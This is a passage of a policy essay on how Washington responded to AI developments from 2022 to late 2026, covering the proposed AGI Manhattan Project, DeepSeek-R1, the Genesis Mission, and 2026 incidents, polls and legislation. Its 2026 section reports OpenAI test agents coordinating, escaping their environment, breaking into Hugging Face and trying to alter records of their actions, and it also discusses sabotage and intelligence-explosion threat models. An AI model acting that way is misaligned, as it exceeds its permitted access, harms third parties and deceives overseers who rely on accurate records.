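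Congress voted about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry in 2022, and competition with China was one of the main arguments. This is the best evidence that fear of a rival can persuade Congress to spend large sums. But the bill took years to pass, and its supporters could also point to a chip shortage that had stopped American car factories and to new jobs in particular states.

### The proposal for an AGI project

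On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Defense Secretary to rate the project "DX", the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others, so on paper the proposal reached step four of the four-step scale.

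The commission did not say what the project would cost. Asked what it would involve, commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it would have to use contracts with AI companies, but that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, suggested faster permits for data centres, according to ThePrint.

The evidence for a race was thin. The commission called the two countries "neck and neck", according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, but it was describing important technologies in general, with each country leading in some. It also said that China had published 575,258 research articles to America's 359,415, and had established more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018. Neither figure shows that China was close to AGI or had a crash programme to reach it.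 The article count is a particularly poor guide because the leading American companies had stopped publishing much of their best work.

China's leaders may not have been racing the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI). RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that discussion of AI in Beijing concentrated on uses in industry and the wider economy, while people in Washington sometimes spoke of a race to AGI. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank that Schmidt founded, disagreed. Its January 2025 memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, named two Beijing institutes that openly aimed at AGI and called for several American "moonshots" at once. One would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge, as in Operation Warp Speed. Yet the think tank thought the United States still led "for now" in the performance of its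 best models.

Congress has not created the project. It came closest with the defence authorization act of December 2025, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI.

The commission's priorities changed too. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new agency for export controls and sanctions, and its most ambitious was a national goal for quantum computing, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. One priority on advanced technology was in a classified annex, which may still have recommended the AGI project. In November 2026 the commission's main proposals on AI were security checks for Chinese models in sensitive uses and tighter conditions on chip exports, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

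### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, previewed four months earlier, on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power could run it. The company had put the cost of the final training run for R1's underlying model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

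Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost $589 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, but added that cheaper AI could be a good thing.

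The fall in share prices mostly affected technology investors, whereas the crash of March 2020 came with mass unemployment. Investors feared that AI companies had been buying too many chips, which gave little support to an emergency programme to buy more. The loss was also temporary, and in July Nvidia became the first company to be worth $4 trillion.

Members of Congress responded mainly with proposals to keep Chinese AI out. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill on 29 January to cut most AI trade and research links with China. In February a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices. A House science subcommittee held a hearing on the company in April, and the House select committee on China accused it of spying on users, copying American models and using restricted chips.

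Hawley's bill did not advance. The main legal change was in the defence act of December 2025, which ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. Negotiators dropped a proposal from the same act that would have made chip companies serve American customers before Chinese ones. That month Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than any the company could legally sell there before. So a year after R1, politicians in Washington had not even agreed on whether to sell China advanced chips.

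### From the AI Action Plan to the Genesis Mission

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which proposed more than 90 federal actions but provided no new money. The plan began by comparing the AI contest with the space race and calling on America to win it. Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, four days before the market fell, so DeepSeek may have influenced it but did not prompt it. On the day the plan came out, Trump also signed an order to speed up permits for data centres, much as Helberg had suggested.

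Three weeks earlier, the Senate had shown how little the argument about China could persuade members when it threatened something they cared about. Republican leaders wanted to stop states from enforcing most of their own AI laws, arguing in part that dozens of different rules would help China win. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill, which protected the states' power to regulate AI. Few votes on AI have been so close to unanimous.

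The administration used its strongest language in November 2025, when Trump created the Genesis Mission. In the order, he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department would build a computing platform from its supercomputers and scientific data, and use AI to speed up research in areas such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and materials. The mission's aim was to apply AI to science and engineering, whereas the commission had proposed trying to reach AGI first. The order gave the government no new power over companies, and any spending depended on money from Congress.

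The programme has grown since then. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reported that the department chose its first 278 projects in July 2026 and had $293 million for them. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described commitments from other agencies and quoted Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, as saying that America's greatest scientific achievements had been "born of national mobilizations".

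Some of the $5 billion was still only planned. The Defense Department expected to contribute over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the following year, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year, equivalent to more than $120 billion today. Even if the agencies spent the whole $5 billion on the Genesis Mission in one year, they would be spending about 4% of that amount.

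Congress has been friendly to the Genesis Mission but has not funded it generously. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers rejected the request. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported that a Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for related work in November. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, said it was "limited by funding". Companies had promised $2.5 billion, mostly as computing and access to their models.

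The administration's 2027 budget proposal also suggests that this was not an emergency. It would cut the National Science Foundation, which has funded AI research for decades, from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion, according to *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026). Not all the leading companies were taking part, either. Anthropic was one of the mission's first partners, but by March 2026 it was suing the administration over a government-wide ban on its products and had disappeared from the mission's list, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*.

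The table gives the highest step each response reached on the four-step scale.

| Episode | Highest step | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| **China after AlphaGo** | 2 | National plan, a coordinating office and research money |
| **Commission's AGI proposal** | 1 (it asked for 4) | A Pentagon steering committee |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 1 | Hearings, and a ban on DeepSeek in Pentagon systems |
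| **AI Action Plan** | 1, and a small part of 3 | Strategy, and faster permits for data centres |
| **Genesis Mission** | 2 | Research grants and a shared computing platform |

Private money is one reason the government has done so little. Companies were already making what some observers describe as the largest technology-driven investment on record, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres, six days before the DeepSeek crash. Unlike the atomic bomb, which only the government would pay for in 1942, AI had private funding, so a member of Congress in 2025 could reasonably believe that the country was mobilizing without a vote.

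### Whether America is behind

According to a 2017 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sputnik frightened Americans into action because it showed both that rockets were a critical technology and that the United States was behind in them. By January 2025, American politicians already largely accepted that AI was critical. DeepSeek's R1 did not show that the United States was behind, since it roughly matched a model OpenAI had already released, and OpenAI had announced a better one in December 2024.

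A country that thinks it is behind in AI has a reason to spend heavily on catching up, while one that thinks it is slightly ahead may prefer to protect its lead by restricting exports, guarding its secrets and leaving its companies alone. Washington has mostly debated the second kind of policy since DeepSeek. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly.

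The size of the American lead in AI depends on how it is measured. Stanford's AI Index found that the gap in user ratings between the best American and Chinese chatbots shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The research organization Epoch AI combined many tests and estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In September 2025 a US government testing centre reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. These results can all be correct, because ordinary users may not notice a difference that matters a great deal to a programmer or a hacker.

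The United States has a clearer lead in computing power. The analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that America would hold "the decisive advantage" if everything came down to computing and the race to AGI. The commission found in November that the gap remained significant, mainly because of American export restrictions, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

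Other measures favour China. The commission's paper *Two Loops* (2026) argued that China could build an advantage by using AI throughout its factories and collecting the data, even if chip controls succeeded. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on China, described Chinese models as near the frontier and widely used by American businesses. Uren (2026) reported in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, a Lawfare article, that 60% of the American requests passing through one popular service in August 2026 went to models with published weights, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much.

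The two committees also concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities it had extracted from American models. If so, China may find it easier to follow than to overtake, although that gives companies no reason to avoid its cheap models. The committee chairmen compared the situation to Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks for years before Congress paid to remove it. Huawei is probably a better comparison than Sputnik, but a much less urgent one, because dependence grows slowly and there is no single date on which everyone notices it. The committees mostly proposed an American alternative, better tracking of Chinese models and stronger defences.

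People who want a larger effort still prefer the comparison to Sputnik. In *China's Sputnik moment* (*Washington Examiner*, July 2026), Leah Siskind wrote that today's equivalent was an AI model trained in China. A Chinese model clearly better than every American one would be a much stronger test than R1. Even then, Americans could be wrong about who was ahead, as they were with the missile gap.

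### The case against an open race

Some critics of a new Manhattan Project think the comparison misleads policymakers. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" by February 2025. She accepts that the nuclear analogy is useful in one respect, because it draws attention to how much power one person can hold. An American president alone can order a nuclear strike, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions.

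A nuclear weapon does its damage when a government uses it, but an AI model might do its damage after its release, when other people use it to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Gibbons wants to give the government space and time to deal with such threats. A race makes that harder because its supporters measure success by speed.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a more strategic objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies. They argue that a Manhattan Project for AGI assumes China would do nothing while the United States gained a decisive advantage. China would have good reason to sabotage the project first, because it would be in danger whether the Americans kept control of the system or lost it. It could begin with spying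 and cyberattacks on training runs, and in an extreme case bomb data centres.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It still supports some government action, and recommends making more chips in the United States and keeping them away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Even the people most worried about China did not agree on a race. Schmidt co-wrote the paper, yet his think tank had asked for Manhattan-style programmes only two months earlier.

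The threat of sabotage may not reliably deter governments from racing for a lead in AI. A government can see a missile launch, but it would struggle to tell which training run would produce a decisive advantage, or when to strike. Companies can also spread their work over many sites and restore damaged models from backups. If leaders doubt that sabotage would work, they might race anyway or attack too early.

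The argument still creates a political problem for anyone who wants a national effort. The original Manhattan Project could stay secret, but a president who wanted trillions of dollars, or large amounts of the public's electricity, would have to explain why, and China would hear the explanation too. If China then openly attacked an American data centre, the country would have an enemy, a date and damage to respond to, which it did not have with DeepSeek, but the public might never find out if China quietly corrupted a training run.

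## The AI incidents of 2026 and the response in Washington

DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors but caused no damage. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and by September some of the industry's leaders were asking for a slowdown. This makes 2026 the best test so far of whether AI shocks can unite American politicians. By early December the government had created new offices, collected voluntary promises, and forced one company to withdraw its models from the public for less than a month, but Congress had not passed a law to restrain the most advanced AI or to fund building it faster.

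### A threat that came before the alarm

The year's best-known threat of compulsion arose from a contract dispute. In February the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful military purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Mint's *Can Anthopic be blacklisted by Trump admin?*, the Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, but it would not accept the company's limits.

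Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. A senior defence official said Hegseth would otherwise use the Defense Production Act to compel the company "regardless of if they want to or not" (Copp and Duncan, *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*).

Lawyers doubted that the Act gave the government that much power. It clearly lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. But Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator said in the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that no government had used it to make a company supply a product the company considered unsafe. President Biden had invoked the Act in a 2023 order for almost the opposite purpose, to make AI companies share their safety test results with the government. Trump repealed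 that order when he returned to office.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused Hegseth's terms. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to Republic World's *Why Trump-Anthropic Row Puts US' Defense Production Act In Spotlight?* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, a direct competitor, questioned the Pentagon's threats. The government had threatened the fourth step of the four-step scale but chose to end its business with the company instead. *AI 2027* assumes that the leading company accepts joint oversight with little resistance, and that assumption looks less safe after this dispute.

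Trump was willing to use the Act for other purposes. On 11 June he invoked it for munitions and supply chains, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

### Voluntary review and forced withdrawal

The first AI shock of the year came in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved unusually good at finding exploitable weaknesses in software. By May the White House was drafting an order on testing new models. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said "it would be insane" not to give intelligence agencies early access. Tech Policy Press' *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) also describes a letter from 62 conservative charity executives, religious leaders, professors and policymakers who wanted the government to approve every frontier model before its release.

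Trump asked for much less in the order he signed. Companies can voluntarily submit a new model for a 30-day safety review. The review also excludes models that anyone can download, including many Chinese ones.

In June the administration also took a far more forceful step, imposing export controls that made Anthropic remove public access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) counts the episode as part of an "unprecedented expansion of federal oversight". The administration lifted the controls around the start of July, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It had used existing powers, without a new vote in Congress, to compel a company to withhold its models, and the controls ended before the year's most serious incident.

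### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI ran roughly 1,200 AI agents separately on tests of their hacking ability. Agents instead coordinated with each other, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and obtained private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the episode as an example of AI systems escaping the environment their developers intended.

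On 23 July, within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut such systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

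The bill would probably not have covered the break-in. It excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. The bill appeared two days after the break-in, so it was almost certainly in preparation beforehand. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready when the problem arrived, which may explain why it addresses a slightly different problem.

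On the same day, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It grew out of a draft they had published in June. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees that day and had taken no further action by early September.

The sponsors agreed on federal oversight but disagreed about which state laws the bill should override. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements in those areas. By November Trahan was rewriting it to override only the weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not accepted the changes.

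### September

On 1 September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber danger, the first of its models to receive the highest rating on the company's own scale. Over the same few weeks, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking AI companies to slow down and the government to intervene. The letter deliberately echoed Einstein's to Roosevelt. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of professing concern while speeding ahead. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. Elon Musk and Altman publicly supported it.

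Another warning came from Chan and colleagues, a group that included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They worried that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, years of progress might take months, which is faster than any legislature can follow. They asked governments to obtain better information from the companies, work out how to slow the process if necessary, and prepare for its effects.

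Trump was unmoved. Asked on 10 September whether he was concerned that AI might cause human extinction, he said "No, I don't have any" and that his concern was failing to win (Sanger and Volz, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*). Within days he also rejected guardrails, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Congress was more receptive. Sanger and Volz report that until that month many members had thought about AI mainly because voters disliked data centres, and that Coxon's resignation prompted Democrats and some Republicans to propose investigations. One engineer's resignation seems to have stirred more of Congress than a break-in by OpenAI's agents, perhaps because a named insider who says he is frightened is easier to understand than an incident report.

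Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone the recess until members had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed, and create a new Cabinet-level agency. Sanders also appeared with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to urge a slowdown. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, called the pairing perhaps the strangest sight of the week. Their agreement showed how broad the unease was, but it did not bring many votes because neither man leads his party in Congress.

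In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow.

The House came close to unanimity once that month, in a vote on electricity costs. On 16 September it voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would tell state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Democrats then blocked the bill in the Senate, where it got 57 votes and most legislation needs 60 to proceed, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). In the week when Washington was most worried about AI, members agreed most readily that households should not pay for it. A crash programme would need far more electricity, so its supporters would first have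 to address members' opposition to making households pay.

### Promises and new offices

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

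On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Consulting these groups is a way to gather opinions and would be an unusual first step for a wartime programme.

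A month later the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American AI from foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The listed threats do not include accidents caused by the companies themselves.

The names come from Trump's order that officials say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to improve the technology's poor public image. A president preparing the country for an emergency would have little need to make AI sound more appealing.

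### Elections, a proof and a spy scandal

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. More than half of voters told an exit poll that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their choice (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). Because the question combined the two, the poll can't separate fear of advanced AI from anger about electricity bills.

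Incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies, data centres and the industry's links with the White House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Early reports called the claim unverified, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the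 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of code long. Within a week, other Anthropic researchers had shortened it to about 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked that version and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that as recently as August, Anthropic had said it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

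This was purely a demonstration, with no victim and no enemy. Investors were not frightened of the company, whose shares had surged the day before in the largest stock-market launch on record. Soon afterwards Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it. Sanders repeated his call for a pause, and Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, said that Congress could not wait until 2027. According to Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian replied that Wang had not said Meta would slow down.

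The strongest push for legislation that month had a different cause. In late October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer and had already been accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the directors.

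Members of both parties then tried to add chip export limits to the annual defence bill. One version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, both supported adding limits of some kind, and negotiations were still under way on 1 December.

Aschenbrenner thought that the discovery of Chinese agents inside American AI companies might finally lead to a national project. This scandal is the closest real event so far. It quickly led the two parties' leaders to agree on denying chips to China rather than on a national project, and several of the bills they drew on predated the scandal.

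### Race, restrain or control

Some of the responses were meant to help the United States beat China. Others would slow or stop AI development, and a third group would leave its pace alone but give the government or the public more say over what companies do.

| Response | Direction | Step | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense Production Act threat, February** | Control | 4, threatened | Trump stopped federal use of Anthropic's products instead |
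| **Export controls on Anthropic's models, June** | Control | 4 | Lifted within a month |
| **Order on model reviews, June** | Control | 1 | Voluntary |
| **AI Kill Switch Act, July** | Restrain | 4 | In committee |
| **FRONTIER Act, July** | Control | Ordinary regulation | In committee, with its sponsors at odds |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September** | Restrain | 4 | Introduced |
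| **US-China channel, September** | Restrain, at most | 1 | Announced |
| **White House accord, September** | Control | 1 | Voluntary |
| **Super Intelligence Force, October** | Unclear | 1 | Led by Clayton |
| **Chip limits in the defence bill, November** | Race | Ordinary regulation | Under negotiation |

Some proposals for control were sweeping. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington State, published an outline that would require AI companies valued at $1 billion or more to have a charter from Congress to operate, and to renew it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the outline does not define an AI company.

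Only one entry in the table concerns the race with China, and it slows China without speeding up the United States. Trump wanted to win the race mostly by leaving AI companies alone, and they were spending so much that a government project looked unnecessary. Chan and colleagues write that the companies are deploying more capital, as a share of GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined.

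### Why the response was so limited

None of the incidents in this account is known to have killed anyone. The most serious one harmed a technology company that most voters had probably never heard of. In March 2020 members of Congress were hearing every day from people who had lost their jobs, and nothing comparable happened in 2026. A shock can prompt a major national response without deaths, as Sputnik did when it led to the creation of NASA, but Sputnik came from an enemy.

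The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company, so there was no foreign adversary to unite against. The chip scandal is a rough comparison. After a Chinese spy became the suspect, the leaders of both parties in the House supported legislation within weeks. The comparison is imperfect because the defence bill passes every year and gives members an easy place to add provisions, while a new regulatory law has to get through several committees on its own. Still, the difference in response is what one would expect if a foreign adversary makes agreement easier.

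Trump's attitude also greatly limited the response. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that officials who wanted to do more were afraid of getting ahead of the President. He also said technology executives would call Trump to complain about a possible new policy, which might then be changed or dropped. Eisenhower had secret photographs to support his calm after Sputnik, while Trump justified his by saying that the United States must not lose to China, which did not contradict the September warnings. Even so, he signed the accord less than three weeks after dismissing the danger, so the alarm seems to have had some effect on him.

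Industry gave politicians no clear message. Amodei, Altman and Musk supported slowing down, but their companies continued to build. Huang said the cybersecurity industry had stirred up the fear. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Coxon's warnings a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public". Members of Congress who wanted to wait could cite a prominent figure to justify it. During the Korean War, by contrast, politicians in both parties knew that North Korea had invaded and did not have to rely on industry leaders to establish it.

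Congress is also poorly organised to deal with AI. The technology affects jobs, defence, energy and policing, so no single committee is in charge. Democrats proposed a select committee in September, but in November some of the incoming chairs lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

Congress may have needed more time, since fewer than five months separated the break-in from early December and an election took up much of that period. The law creating NASA came almost ten months after Sputnik, and the one creating the Department of Homeland Security came fourteen months after September 11. But Congress has acted much faster in large emergencies, passing the Defense Production Act within eleven weeks of the invasion of South Korea. AI was also not a new subject in 2026. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings on it in 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg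 recall that the meetings led to a report that stressed new funding, while several bipartisan AI bills failed to become law.

The lack of a foreign enemy and the President's attitude probably mattered most, and they reinforced each other. Trump opposed regulation, the obvious remedy when an American company is at fault, whereas responding to a Chinese attack would have fit the policy he already had. The elections only partly change this. Democrats will have 56 senators, fewer than the 60 needed to pass most bills and well short of the 67 needed, along with two-thirds of the House, to override a veto.

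### The case that Washington got it about right

Some people think the government did little because little was needed. The break-in began in a test that, in OpenAI's words, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", so a sceptic can say that the agents did what they had been told, but in the wrong place. The remedy would then be better test facilities, which OpenAI has a strong incentive to build. On this view, an emergency law would mostly have protected the public against a hypothetical danger. Physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein goes further, saying there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger is the people who control the software.

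The warnings come with major caveats. The argument of Chan and colleagues depends partly on *r*, the returns to research effort. If AI systems did all AI research, progress would accelerate with *r* above 1, because each improvement would add more research capacity than the next one used up, and would fade with *r* below 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, which would make progress ten times faster in about a year and a half if nothing else got in the way. But those estimates come from limited data in three subfields, and a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent the acceleration altogether. AI might also surpass people in mathematics and hacking long before it does so in general, which would fit both the Riemann proof and the break-in and would give governments longer to respond.

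This is a good argument against a crash effort in 2026, in either direction. It is less convincing as a defence of everything Washington failed to do. The agents hacked the wrong target and also tried to alter the records that would have shown what they had done. Anthropic's forecast about the Riemann hypothesis was wrong within three months, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on the companies to say when something important is close. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

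Sanger and Volz contrast the government's calm with Vice President Dick Cheney's rule after September 11 that even a 1% chance of a terrible attack required action. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10%. The contrast is a little unfair, because Cheney adopted his rule only after an attack had killed nearly 3,000 people. The Hart-Rudman commission's earlier warnings had led to little action, as Hubinger's has so far. Nobody can check Hubinger's estimate, but Chan and colleagues' first request is that companies report how much of their research AI is doing and how fast it is improving. This would cost very little and would help a sceptic prove them wrong.

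## What polls and crisis exercises suggest about the next shock

Americans were wary of AI well before the incidents of 2026. In June 2025, 50% of adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about its growing role in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. By September 2026, most thought the technology was developing too fast. But few rank AI above the country's other problems, and Americans agree much less when a question mentions China. Polls can't reproduce an emergency, so researchers have also run simulated crises with officials and experts.

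### More worry than urgency

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents to a Politico poll the same month saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

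Most workers seem to expect AI and other technology to threaten other people's jobs rather than their own. A Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* found that 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

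Gallup measures salience by asking, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and can name more than one problem. The table shows some of the 2026 answers from Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

| Problem named | April | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government, poor leadership** | 28% | 26% | 28% | 25% | 30% |
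| **Cost of living, inflation** | 11% | 14% | 11% | 16% | 13% |
| **Immigration** | 11% | 9% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| **War in the Middle East** | 8% | 4% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| **Advancement of computers and technology** | 1% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| **Situation with China** | Under 0.5% | 1% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% | None |

The July interviews ran from 1 to 19 July (Gallup, 2026), ending just before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done at Hugging Face. July and August therefore make a fair before-and-after comparison, and the difference is too small to mean much. The September survey began on the first of the month, probably too early to capture the effect of all that month's warnings. In November, the leading economic answers were still the cost of living (20%) and the economy in general (16%), according to UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%*.

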